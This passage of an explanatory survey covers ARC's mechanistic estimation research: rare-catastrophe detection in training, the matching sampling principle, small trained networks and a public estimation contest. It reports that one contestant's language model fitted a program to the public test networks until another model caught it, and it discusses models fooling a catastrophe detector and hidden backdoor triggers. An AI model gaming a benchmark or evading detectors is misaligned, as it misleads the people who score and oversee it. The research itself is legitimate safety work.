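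The DeepMind team's case for pragmatic work could be right even if proof-grade understanding is possible, because it depends on A, the value of what the same researchers could do instead. Anthropic repaired a failing test of Sonnet 4.5 with one pair of prompts. Opportunities like that increase what researchers give up by making a slow bet, and the size of the increase depends on the time available. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that only two to five years remain.

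## November 2025 to January 2026: a measurable target and networks of a few hundred parameters

Before 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. It had surprise accounting and a list of properties that a method should have, but Hilton said in *Low Probability Estimation* that it had always been confusing why those requirements were necessary. In November 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced a simpler test. It applies to the number that a heuristic explanation yields, which ARC now calls a mechanistic estimate. For the same amount of compute, this estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs. Anyone can make that comparison on a particular network, so outsiders can now see whether ARC is failing.

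### What the estimates are for

ARC wants to use the estimates in a training scheme. Developers first build a catastrophe detector C, which reads an output of the model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a team of copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. Running C may take much longer than running M, so developers can't check every output once M is in use.

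They use the detector in training instead. One optimiser adjusts a distribution D of inputs to make catastrophes as common as possible, while another adjusts M's weights to make them as rare as possible. Both optimisers use the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. If developers estimated this average by sampling, most training steps would include no catastrophes, because they are rare, and so would provide nothing to train against.

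A model smarter than the detector could also fool it. ARC proposes adding an anomaly detector and training M against both detectors, so that an output also counts as a failure if it looks harmless for an unusual reason. ARC has since put aside the anomaly detection that this part of the plan depends on.

Knowing the structure of the model and the detector could make up for the missing samples. In ARC's example, somebody studies the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once. They also find that the conditions are independent for inputs drawn from D. If each condition holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

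10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case, which would take 32 years at a billion runs a second. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million runs, or 3 million in total. That is a minimum, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million runs for each condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, using three billion times fewer runs than plain sampling.

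All of this saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they tend to occur together, the true probability is far higher than an estimate that assumes independence, as with Matolcsi's untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. Samples could easily miss this correlation, so somebody has to use the structure to show that the conditions are independent.

Hilton described a similar case in his talk, in which a model misbehaves when its input indicates that the year is 2032. Developers can't write convincing news from 2032, but they can fill in details such as the president's name at random. The model might have three neurons that each respond to one such detail. An estimator could use the weights to detect that the three neurons firing together would set off the bad behaviour, even if nobody had found an input that makes all three fire. Training against the estimate could then remove the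 trigger.

ARC would describe realistic inputs with a second network that turns random bits into text or images, so the explanation behind the estimate has to cover that network, the model and the detector as one long computation. If the detector is a team of GPT-5s, explaining it is at least as hard as explaining GPT-5. A member of Hilton's audience pointed out that real threats would involve long interactions rather than single inputs. Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle a model that writes and runs programs as it works, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

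### The matching sampling principle

ARC thinks such estimates are possible because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, if people can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, an algorithm with a suitable explanation can estimate it at least as well, using the same compute, by reasoning from the network's structure.

The formal version uses these symbols:

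| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M, θ | A network's architecture and its weights |
| G | The estimator, an algorithm that returns a number |
| π | The explanation, a string of bits that G reads |
| ε | The tolerance; a smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time |
| c | The context, a random part of the question |
| x | The random input over which G has to find the average |

The principle holds that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π at most a fixed number of times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

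- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- The average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x)]² is at most ε² × the average over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error come from sampling. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. Setting N = 1/ε² gives the right-hand side of the inequality. For example, if a network answers yes or no equally often, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most 0.25/10,000, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point.

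ARC added the context because its first version of the principle asked only one question about each network, so the explanation could consist of the answer. Now the explanation is written first and the context is drawn at random afterwards. If the context has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for a string about as long as the weights to list the answers. ARC can only require the estimator to do well on average over contexts, because a context could itself be a complicated program that the explanation doesn't cover.

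### Why match sampling and not beat it?

ARC illustrates the idea with a logic circuit that has 100 input bits. By a simple estimate, the circuit outputs a 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and the gap is too large to be chance. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. The gap may arise because several gates share inputs. If so, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can use it to correct its figure without running the circuit.

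Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs a 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so the explanation can only rule out the other 90 bits, and the estimator has to run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. This gives the exact answer with about a tenth of the compute that sampling needs to detect the gap from 50%.

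If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. The improvement is modest because the only way to learn about patternless behaviour is to run the network. ARC therefore aims to match sampling in every case and hopes that such a method will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

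The training scheme depends on that hope, because matching the accuracy of sampling is of very little use for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability p, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is below the limit of roughly ε²p whenever p is less than ε². With time for a million runs, an estimator can therefore return zero for any catastrophe rarer than one in a million and still meet the limit.

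### An undefined word and an explanation taken on trust

Plain sampling already satisfies the limits on time and error, so the principle would be trivially true without the requirement that G be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

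For example, suppose the explanation gives only a reason to expect an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and gets a 1 each time. Anyone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. If the network does output a 1 every time, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, but the estimator can't return the right answer without it.

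ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method draws no random samples, though ARC admits this isn't entirely correct. Hilton said ARC can usually tell with some confidence whether a method is mechanistic, but can't yet give a definition that others could apply. So nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands. Failing to find a good explanation for one network wouldn't refute it, since the principle is only that one exists. People can still test a particular method by measuring its error and compute, and they will usually agree on whether it is mechanistic.

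The explanation doesn't have to be checkable. ARC imagines a training process that tries a huge number of random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is, purely by luck, far from what its structure suggests. An algorithm that tracked the training could record this fact in the explanation but couldn't prove it briefly, so the estimator has to use it without checking it. Requiring checkable explanations would mean giving the estimator more time, by a factor proportional to the number of weights. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical.

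This gives up one of the main advantages of compact proofs, whose bounds stay true however bad the explanation is. Confidence in ARC's number has to come from the process that produced the explanation.

ARC has a second version of the principle that covers training, because an explanation is no use if nobody can find it. Under this version, every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices and takes at most a fixed multiple of the time. It builds up the explanation while training builds up the network. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. But the explanations would be accurate only on average across training runs, so a company that trains a single frontier model would still need some reason to think that its model was not an exception.

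### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC thinks most networks contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand, so an explanation could be as incomprehensible as the network. The training scheme doesn't require people to understand the explanation, because it uses only the estimated probability.

Hilton said that the formal conjecture does not restrict what the string of bits contains. In ARC's practical algorithms, it might be something like a matrix broken down into its main patterns. He conceded that "explanation" may be a poor word for this. The drawback is that if such a string made no sense, nobody would notice by reading it.

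### Small networks with real structure

By late 2025, ARC had estimates that competed with sampling for some networks with random weights, which have little structure to find. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. In its first serious attempt at them, ARC studied two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, and it had a partial solution.

In January 2026, soon after Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn restarted the argument about ambitious interpretability, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks trained to perform simple tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC mostly could not explain them. ARC thinks researchers in ambitious interpretability have put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

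ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 7, 1 the right answer is "first", because 3 is the second-largest. This is also the task Matolcsi said he would be impressed to see ARC explain. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. At each step, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' previous values, and replaces a negative sum with zero. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position. ARC draws the numbers from a standard bell curve and tries to explain each network's accuracy.

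| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

### The 10-parameter network, region by region

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this by hand, which makes the trained one easier to follow. Call the numbers x₀ and x₁ and the neurons A and B. After both numbers, the perfect network has

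A = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and B = max(0, x₀ − x₁).

It gives the first position a score of A − B and the second a score of B − A. For 3 and then 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the first position scores higher, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

The trained network's weights have the right signs but slightly different sizes. If x₀ is positive, it computes

A = max(0, x₁ − a·x₀) and B = max(0, c·x₀ − x₁),

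where a is between 0 and 1 and c is at least 1. The second position's lead over the first is Δ = qB − pA, where p and q are positive and come from the final weights. The network should make Δ positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is. Its behaviour depends on which neurons are on:

| Where x₁ lies | Neurons on | Δ | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a·x₀ | B | q(c·x₀ − x₁), always positive | Always |
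| Between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | A and B | (pa + qc)x₀ − (p + q)x₁ | Except for some near-ties |
| Above c·x₀ | A | −p(x₁ − a·x₀), always negative | Always |

Mistakes can therefore happen only in the middle region. If pa + qc were equal to p + q, Δ would change sign exactly where x₁ equals x₀, and the answer in that region would always be right. In the trained network, the two sums agree to within about one part in 2,048. Three similar regions cover negative values of x₀. One of them contains the near-ties, and the match there is similarly close.

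To get the error rate, plot x₀ against x₁. The correct boundary between the two answers is the diagonal line x₀ = x₁. The network's boundary has a slope that differs from the diagonal's by about 1/2,048, so it is rotated by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong for points in the two thin wedges between these lines, one on each side of the origin. Pairs of bell-curve numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

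(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

The calculated error rate is very close to the one ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Fourteen come from checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1. Another 4 come from comparing the sizes of the two coefficients in each of the four outer regions, although the result seems to follow from the earlier checks. The two close matches add 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Almost no surprise is left, since the calculation is essentially exact.

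ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise is no larger than the amount of optimisation used to choose the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits is a plausible amount, because it probably took optimisation during training to make the sums match so closely. But ARC did not measure the amount, so calling this a full understanding is partly a judgement.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking region by region soon becomes impossible. A network with 16 neurons and ten steps has up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of neurons being on or off, though many never occur. Checking them all would take far longer than sampling, and the explanation would contain far more bits than the weights.

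The 32-parameter network is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept a pure region-by-region check as an explanation. ARC found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one check cover several regions. Hilton used this method to produce two estimates of the accuracy with different amounts of compute, and ARC found that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that the explanation is complete, but it learned enough to build an improved version of the network by hand. The improved version is wrong on about 1 in 10,000 sequences, compared with 150 in 10,000 for the trained network.

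In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same as neuron 7, except that neuron 6 ignores the number just before the latest and neuron 1 ignores the one before that.

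For example, after the network reads 3, 7, 1, neuron 7 holds 7 − 1 = 6. Neuron 6 leaves out the 7 and holds 3 − 1 = 2. The difference, 4, is the gap between the largest number and the second-largest. Leaving numbers out is useful for this task because when the largest number is left out, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall.

ARC extended this idea to build a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. This network is 99% accurate but needs 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it must be doing something at least partly different. Most of its other 11 neurons have many more strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC has not used what it knows to produce an adequate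 estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, so by its own definition it hasn't explained the network.

### An open challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and match sampling's squared error with the same compute. The method has to do well on average over many versions of the network, because a lucky guess of 95% on one version shouldn't count. The simplest way to create these versions is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably. Training new networks from different random starting points is better but takes more compute, and ARC supplies five networks trained this way.

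Sampling is hard to beat here. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do easily. Those runs estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one, would be a major research breakthrough.

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One of them studied four neurons and found that the signals they receive from the previous step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those signals, though only about 95% in some groups of inputs. The reader hadn't worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern or how the network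 tracks the second-largest number's position.

The other reader, Martin Keane, set all inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network then made no mistakes. Switching off almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so the unexplained neurons matter. Keane also found that the network handles a sequence differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. In both cases, the neurons' values follow a spiral over time, and the final weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes the two cases.

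Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step, given the positions of the two largest numbers. Once that is known, the later steps become ordinary matrix multiplications that combine into a single matrix. This simplifies the problem, but so far it only describes a sequence with two numbers in it. The network makes no mistakes on those sequences, so its 4.7% error rate must come from the effect of the other eight numbers. An estimate that left them out would put the accuracy at 100%, and about 20 random runs would give an equally good estimate. There seems to be no published solution to the challenge as of December 2026.

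### What the gap in size means

A trillion-parameter model is about 2.3 billion times the size of the 432-parameter network and 31 billion times the size of the 32-parameter network, the largest that ARC more or less understands. If people had to analyse the neurons one at a time, proof-grade interpretability of a trillion-parameter model would be infeasible, particularly since going from 32 parameters to 432 was already too difficult.

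The figures matter less if an algorithm finds the explanation. The same basic training procedure automatically sets the weights of a network whether it has ten or a trillion. ARC wants to automate explanation in the same way, using compute that grows in proportion to the compute used for training. It regards the work on these three networks as a warm-up done with fairly traditional methods, and expects that a solution for the 432-parameter network will have to be mostly algorithmic.

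A larger network might be easier to explain in one respect. ARC's estimates for random networks assume very wide layers, where the quirks of individual neurons tend to average out, and 16 neurons are too few for that. But a language model contains far more kinds of structure than a network trained on one task. ARC considers explaining the networks in *AlgZoo* practically a prerequisite for explaining a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. The better measure of progress is therefore how the error and compute of a single automatic method change between 10 parameters and 1,408, but ARC does not yet have such a method.

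## May to October 2026: estimates for random networks and a public contest

The 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo* remained unexplained, but ARC made much more progress on larger, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average outputs of networks with more than 300,000 random weights without running them. For the same compute, their estimates were often far more accurate than those from sampling.

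The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a grid of weights and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each result. The inputs come from a standard bell curve. The team drew each network's weights at random and then fixed them. The algorithm had to estimate that network's average output over the inputs. Most theory about random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the weights, so its results don't distinguish one network from another.

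### Following a distribution through a network

The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean. The second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance, which is exactly what the presumption of independence leaves out:

E[XY] = κ[X] × κ[Y] + κ[X, Y].

Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for bell curves, so they measure how far a distribution is from one.

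Suppose two neurons receive inputs X and Y, each from a standard bell curve, with a covariance of 0.6. Both neurons apply ReLU. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second result from the first, which gives a difference D, and applies ReLU again. To estimate its average output, we first need the cumulants after the first ReLU. Each result has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is 0.180. D therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of

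0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.

If D followed a bell curve, the average of ReLU(D) would be 0.399 × √0.322, or about 0.23. Ignoring the covariance would give 0.33. The true value is 0.18. The 0.23 estimate is still too high because D doesn't follow a bell curve: it is exactly zero for 35% of inputs, when both neurons are off. Correcting for D's fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.21. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so its input is much closer to a bell curve and the corrections shrink quickly.

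The covariance of 0.180 comes from a Hermite expansion, which rewrites the activation function as a sum of standard polynomials. Each polynomial contributes its own term to the result. For two standard bell-curve inputs with covariance ρ,

Cov[ReLU(X), ReLU(Y)] = 0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

With ρ = 0.6, the first three terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001. The full algorithm, called cumulant propagation, repeats these calculations for every layer:

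1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K. For the inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each grid of weights W, combine the cumulants. The new means are weighted sums of the old ones, a covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ, and third-order cumulants need three copies of W. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, use the first few terms of the Hermite expansion to work out the new cumulants from the old ones.
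4. At the output, return the means.

Step 3 needs a correction. In a network 256 neurons wide, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 0.06, so the later terms hardly matter. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width. With ρ = 1, the first term alone gives 0.25, but the right answer is 0.341. The algorithm therefore separately handles cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, by also expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, it also tracks one number from the next order up. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

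Christiano, Neyman and Xu described cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022, and other researchers had already passed means and covariances through neural networks. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how large its errors are.

### Matching sampling, then beating it

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reduce the squared error to ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer in a network of width n, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². The paper's first theorem is that cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of the same order in the same time. The second covers a faster version that stores the higher-order cumulants in compressed form. For example, the third-order cumulants of 256 neurons would fill a table of 17 million numbers, but they can be built from much smaller grids. When ε² is at most about 1/n², this version takes time proportional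 to n/ε², n times less than sampling. For a width of 1,000 and a squared error of one in a million, that is a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

Those constants matter because the theorems describe what happens as the width grows without limit at a fixed depth, so they don't guarantee that the algorithm wins at any particular width. The theorems also require independent random weights and polynomial activation functions. The team expects the proofs to extend to ReLU, which is not a polynomial. The error is an average over random networks, so it could be larger for any one network.

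Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the outputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, a deeper network would need to be proportionally wider for the same accuracy.

To measure the errors, the team ran each test network on about 17 billion inputs and compared the averages with the estimates. At a width of 256, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling with evenly spread inputs instead of random ones improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about ten. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The savings in running time are smaller, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the time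 in the team's current code.

The estimates now have both kinds of support that a claim of controlled error needs: a theorem about a class of networks and close agreement with very large samples. They also work despite the structureless noise that ruined the worst-case bounds in the compact proofs, because an estimate can assume that random terms cancel.

### Rare events and training

The advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing. They gave cumulant propagation about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling for probabilities below about one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every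 alternative the team tried until the probabilities fell to around one in 50 million.

This result is much better than that of ARC's first attempt at low probability estimation in 2024, which did worse than importance sampling. But the earlier test used trained language models, whereas the rare event here is one neuron having an unusually large input in a network with no hidden trigger.

The estimates can also replace sampling in training, because one can calculate how they change with each weight. The team trained a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, each with four hidden layers, without running either on sampled inputs. The small network learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that its weights stop being random once training begins, so the theorems no longer apply.

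Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the first part of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so estimating the behaviour of random networks is the base case, or part of it. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the algorithm needs no explanation beyond the weights themselves. A backdoor or a deceptive strategy would be learned structure, so the base case provides no evidence that ARC can find either one. However, failure at the base case would have been a serious setback for the plan.

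Even the base case of random networks is incomplete, because nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the networks keep getting deeper, or as the required accuracy keeps increasing in a narrow network.

### Other random problems

A week later, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, applied related ideas to problems outside neural networks. One is to estimate what share of true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logical formula, which is a list of conditions that each involve three variables. If we score each condition 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the product of the scores is 1 only when every condition holds, so this share is the average of the product over all assignments. Each condition holds for 7/8 of assignments, so the presumption of independence would give (7/8)ᵐ for m conditions.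 An accurate method has to correct for the variables that conditions share. Another problem is to estimate how often a random point lies on the correct side of many random planes. These problems have no learned parameters either.

ARC also conjectured that a mechanistic method could always beat sampling, even if only by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement for random logical formulas and two other problems, one of which doesn't depend on randomness in the structure. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture during a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic methods to do as well as sampling. Any advantage over sampling on trained networks will have to come from those networks'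 particular structure.

### A contest anyone could enter

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that these algorithms break down as networks get deeper and that ARC was very confident they could be improved significantly. ARC allowed sampling because it wanted the most accurate method of any kind, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

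Contestants submitted a program that receives a random network's weights and returns the average value of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest page of the company that ran it, gives the scoring rule for each network:

score = squared error × max(f, compute used / compute allowed).

Lower scores are better. The number f, which limits the reward for using less compute, was 0.5 in the early rules and 0.1 by Phase 2. A program that exceeds the allowance is scored as if it had answered zero for every neuron, with no discount. The organisers planned to decide the final ranking on new networks, to stop contestants from tailoring programs to the public ones.

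The organisers made the networks four times deeper for Phase 1 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), then wider and shallower for Phase 2 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | Weights | Layers divided by width | Operations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.5 million | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
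| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the allowance was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. But if the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, a method that tracks third-order cumulants should have a relative squared error 512 times larger in Phase 1 than in Phase 2.

### Phase 1: better sampling wins

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a typical one. The method runs each network on the same 66,048 inputs. Their directions are spread so evenly that, for any polynomial of degree five or less, the average over these inputs equals the average over all directions. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower than that of plain sampling. Faster matrix multiplication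 reduced its compute to 64% of the allowance, which brought the total advantage to 4.2 times.

This program draws no random samples while it runs, so it passes ARC's rule of thumb for a mechanistic method. But it isn't mechanistic in the sense ARC cares about, because the inputs are chosen without looking at the weights and the program still relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the contestants' write-ups with the help of a language model. Several contestants had arrived at nearly the same set of inputs. One of them proved that, in an idealised model of very wide networks, no fixed set of that size with positive weights could improve on it by more than about 0.02% on a standard measure of error. This approach therefore has little room left for improvement, unless the program adapts the inputs or their weights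 to each network.

Methods that only passed distributions through the network did worse. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries, a mechanistic program based on ARC's paper and a program built for the best score. According to the census, the mechanistic program scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ and the other scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better. The mechanistic program did improve on ARC's algorithm by keeping a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants, which cut the squared error by 77% compared with tracking only the third order. The better-scoring program ran the network on fixed inputs, then used cumulants from the first part of the network to correct the result, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

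Another contestant tested how well a method based only on means and covariances could do. Given the true means and covariances at every layer, it would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, three times worse than the first-place entry when Phase 1 closed. When the census came out, that entry's author had not explained how it worked. AIcrowd had just removed two entries with even better scores, whose accuracy no published technique could account for.

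Depth explains part of this outcome. In the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute. The table shows the analytic method's squared error divided by sampling's, so a figure below 1 means the analytic method was more accurate.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
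|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the Phase 1 shape, 256 wide and 32 layers deep, the two methods tied. Much of the remaining difference from the contest comes from the budget, since this comparison allowed only about 512 runs at that width, compared with 65,000 in the contest. Sampling error keeps falling with more runs, but a method that tracks a fixed set of cumulants stops improving. To use a larger budget, it has to track higher-order cumulants, which ARC's algorithm does poorly in deep networks.

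### Phase 2: cumulants return

AIcrowd changed the shape for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, so their success there doesn't overturn the Phase 1 result, but it does show how large their advantage can be when the shape is favourable. 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, published in September, gives the code and methods of an entry that ranked about tenth. The entry scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better than the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ that 504aldo gives for pure sampling, and about 70 times better than ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances.

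The entry tracks third-order cumulants. ARC's published version would have needed 3.7 times the compute allowed, so most of the work went into reducing the compute it needed. Each layer adds some departure from a bell curve, and every later layer transforms it. 504aldo found that the contributions from early layers gradually settle into a smaller set of patterns, which the program can store together. Dropping those contributions made the result far worse. The final version used a quarter of the compute allowed.

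Tracking the fourth-order cumulants in full took too much compute, but 504aldo noticed that the part that mattered was close to a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. Using this approximation halved the error and added almost no compute. 504aldo fitted the multipliers on eight public networks and doesn't know why the pattern holds, so even this largely mechanistic program relies on an observed regularity that hasn't been derived from the mathematics. The program's accuracy on other random networks of the same shape is easy to check by sampling, but nothing guarantees it for a different kind of network.

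Adding samples helped crude analytic methods more than good ones. The forum post *[Phase 2 write-up] Complementary errors beat either branch* describes an entry that takes 75% of its answer from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. The two methods' errors were nearly unrelated, so the mixture's squared error was about 25% lower than the first version's. 504aldo tried combining sampling with the third-order method, but no version reduced the noise in the samples enough to be worthwhile.

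Language models did much of the work in both phases, as ARC had hoped. ARC wanted to find out how far they could get on a research problem with a clear numerical target. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's estimator code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Such a target also creates an incentive to cheat. According to the census, one contestant's language model fitted a program to the public test networks, until a second model detected this. Another contestant found and disclosed a bug that counted some operations as using about half the compute they really used.

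Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A contestant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but as of early December neither the final ranking nor the organisers' planned report on the methods seems to be public. In September, the leaders had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used only about 15% of the allowance. 504aldo suspected that they had found a more efficient way to include fourth-order cumulants, but the leaders had not published their methods, so it isn't yet clear whether the best entry was mechanistic.

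## Summer 2026: the case for the bet in probabilities

While outside contestants were improving on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) algorithms for random networks, two people at ARC publicly explained why they thought the whole plan was worth pursuing. In June 2026, Michael Winer described what the plan requires and how much of it exists. Later that summer, Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he gave numerical estimates of the plan's chances of success.

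### What the plan requires

In Winer's account, ARC would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn each discovery into advice for a mechanistic estimator. Given a description of the inputs, the estimator would supply the probability of catastrophe that ARC's training scheme requires. The plan requires four ingredients, plus an optional fifth.

| Ingredient | What it has to do | State in June 2026 |
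|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Estimate average behaviour without extrapolating from samples | Work for wide networks with random weights |
| Finding structure | Detect what training adds to the weights and correct the estimate | ARC does not fully understand one non-trivial example |
| Real-world data | Describe inputs such as the questions people ask ChatGPT | Well-defined questions that ARC has barely started on |
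| Something to align to | Score outputs or outcomes by a precise mathematical rule | Very little recent work; in Winer's view the most neglected part |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | Tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

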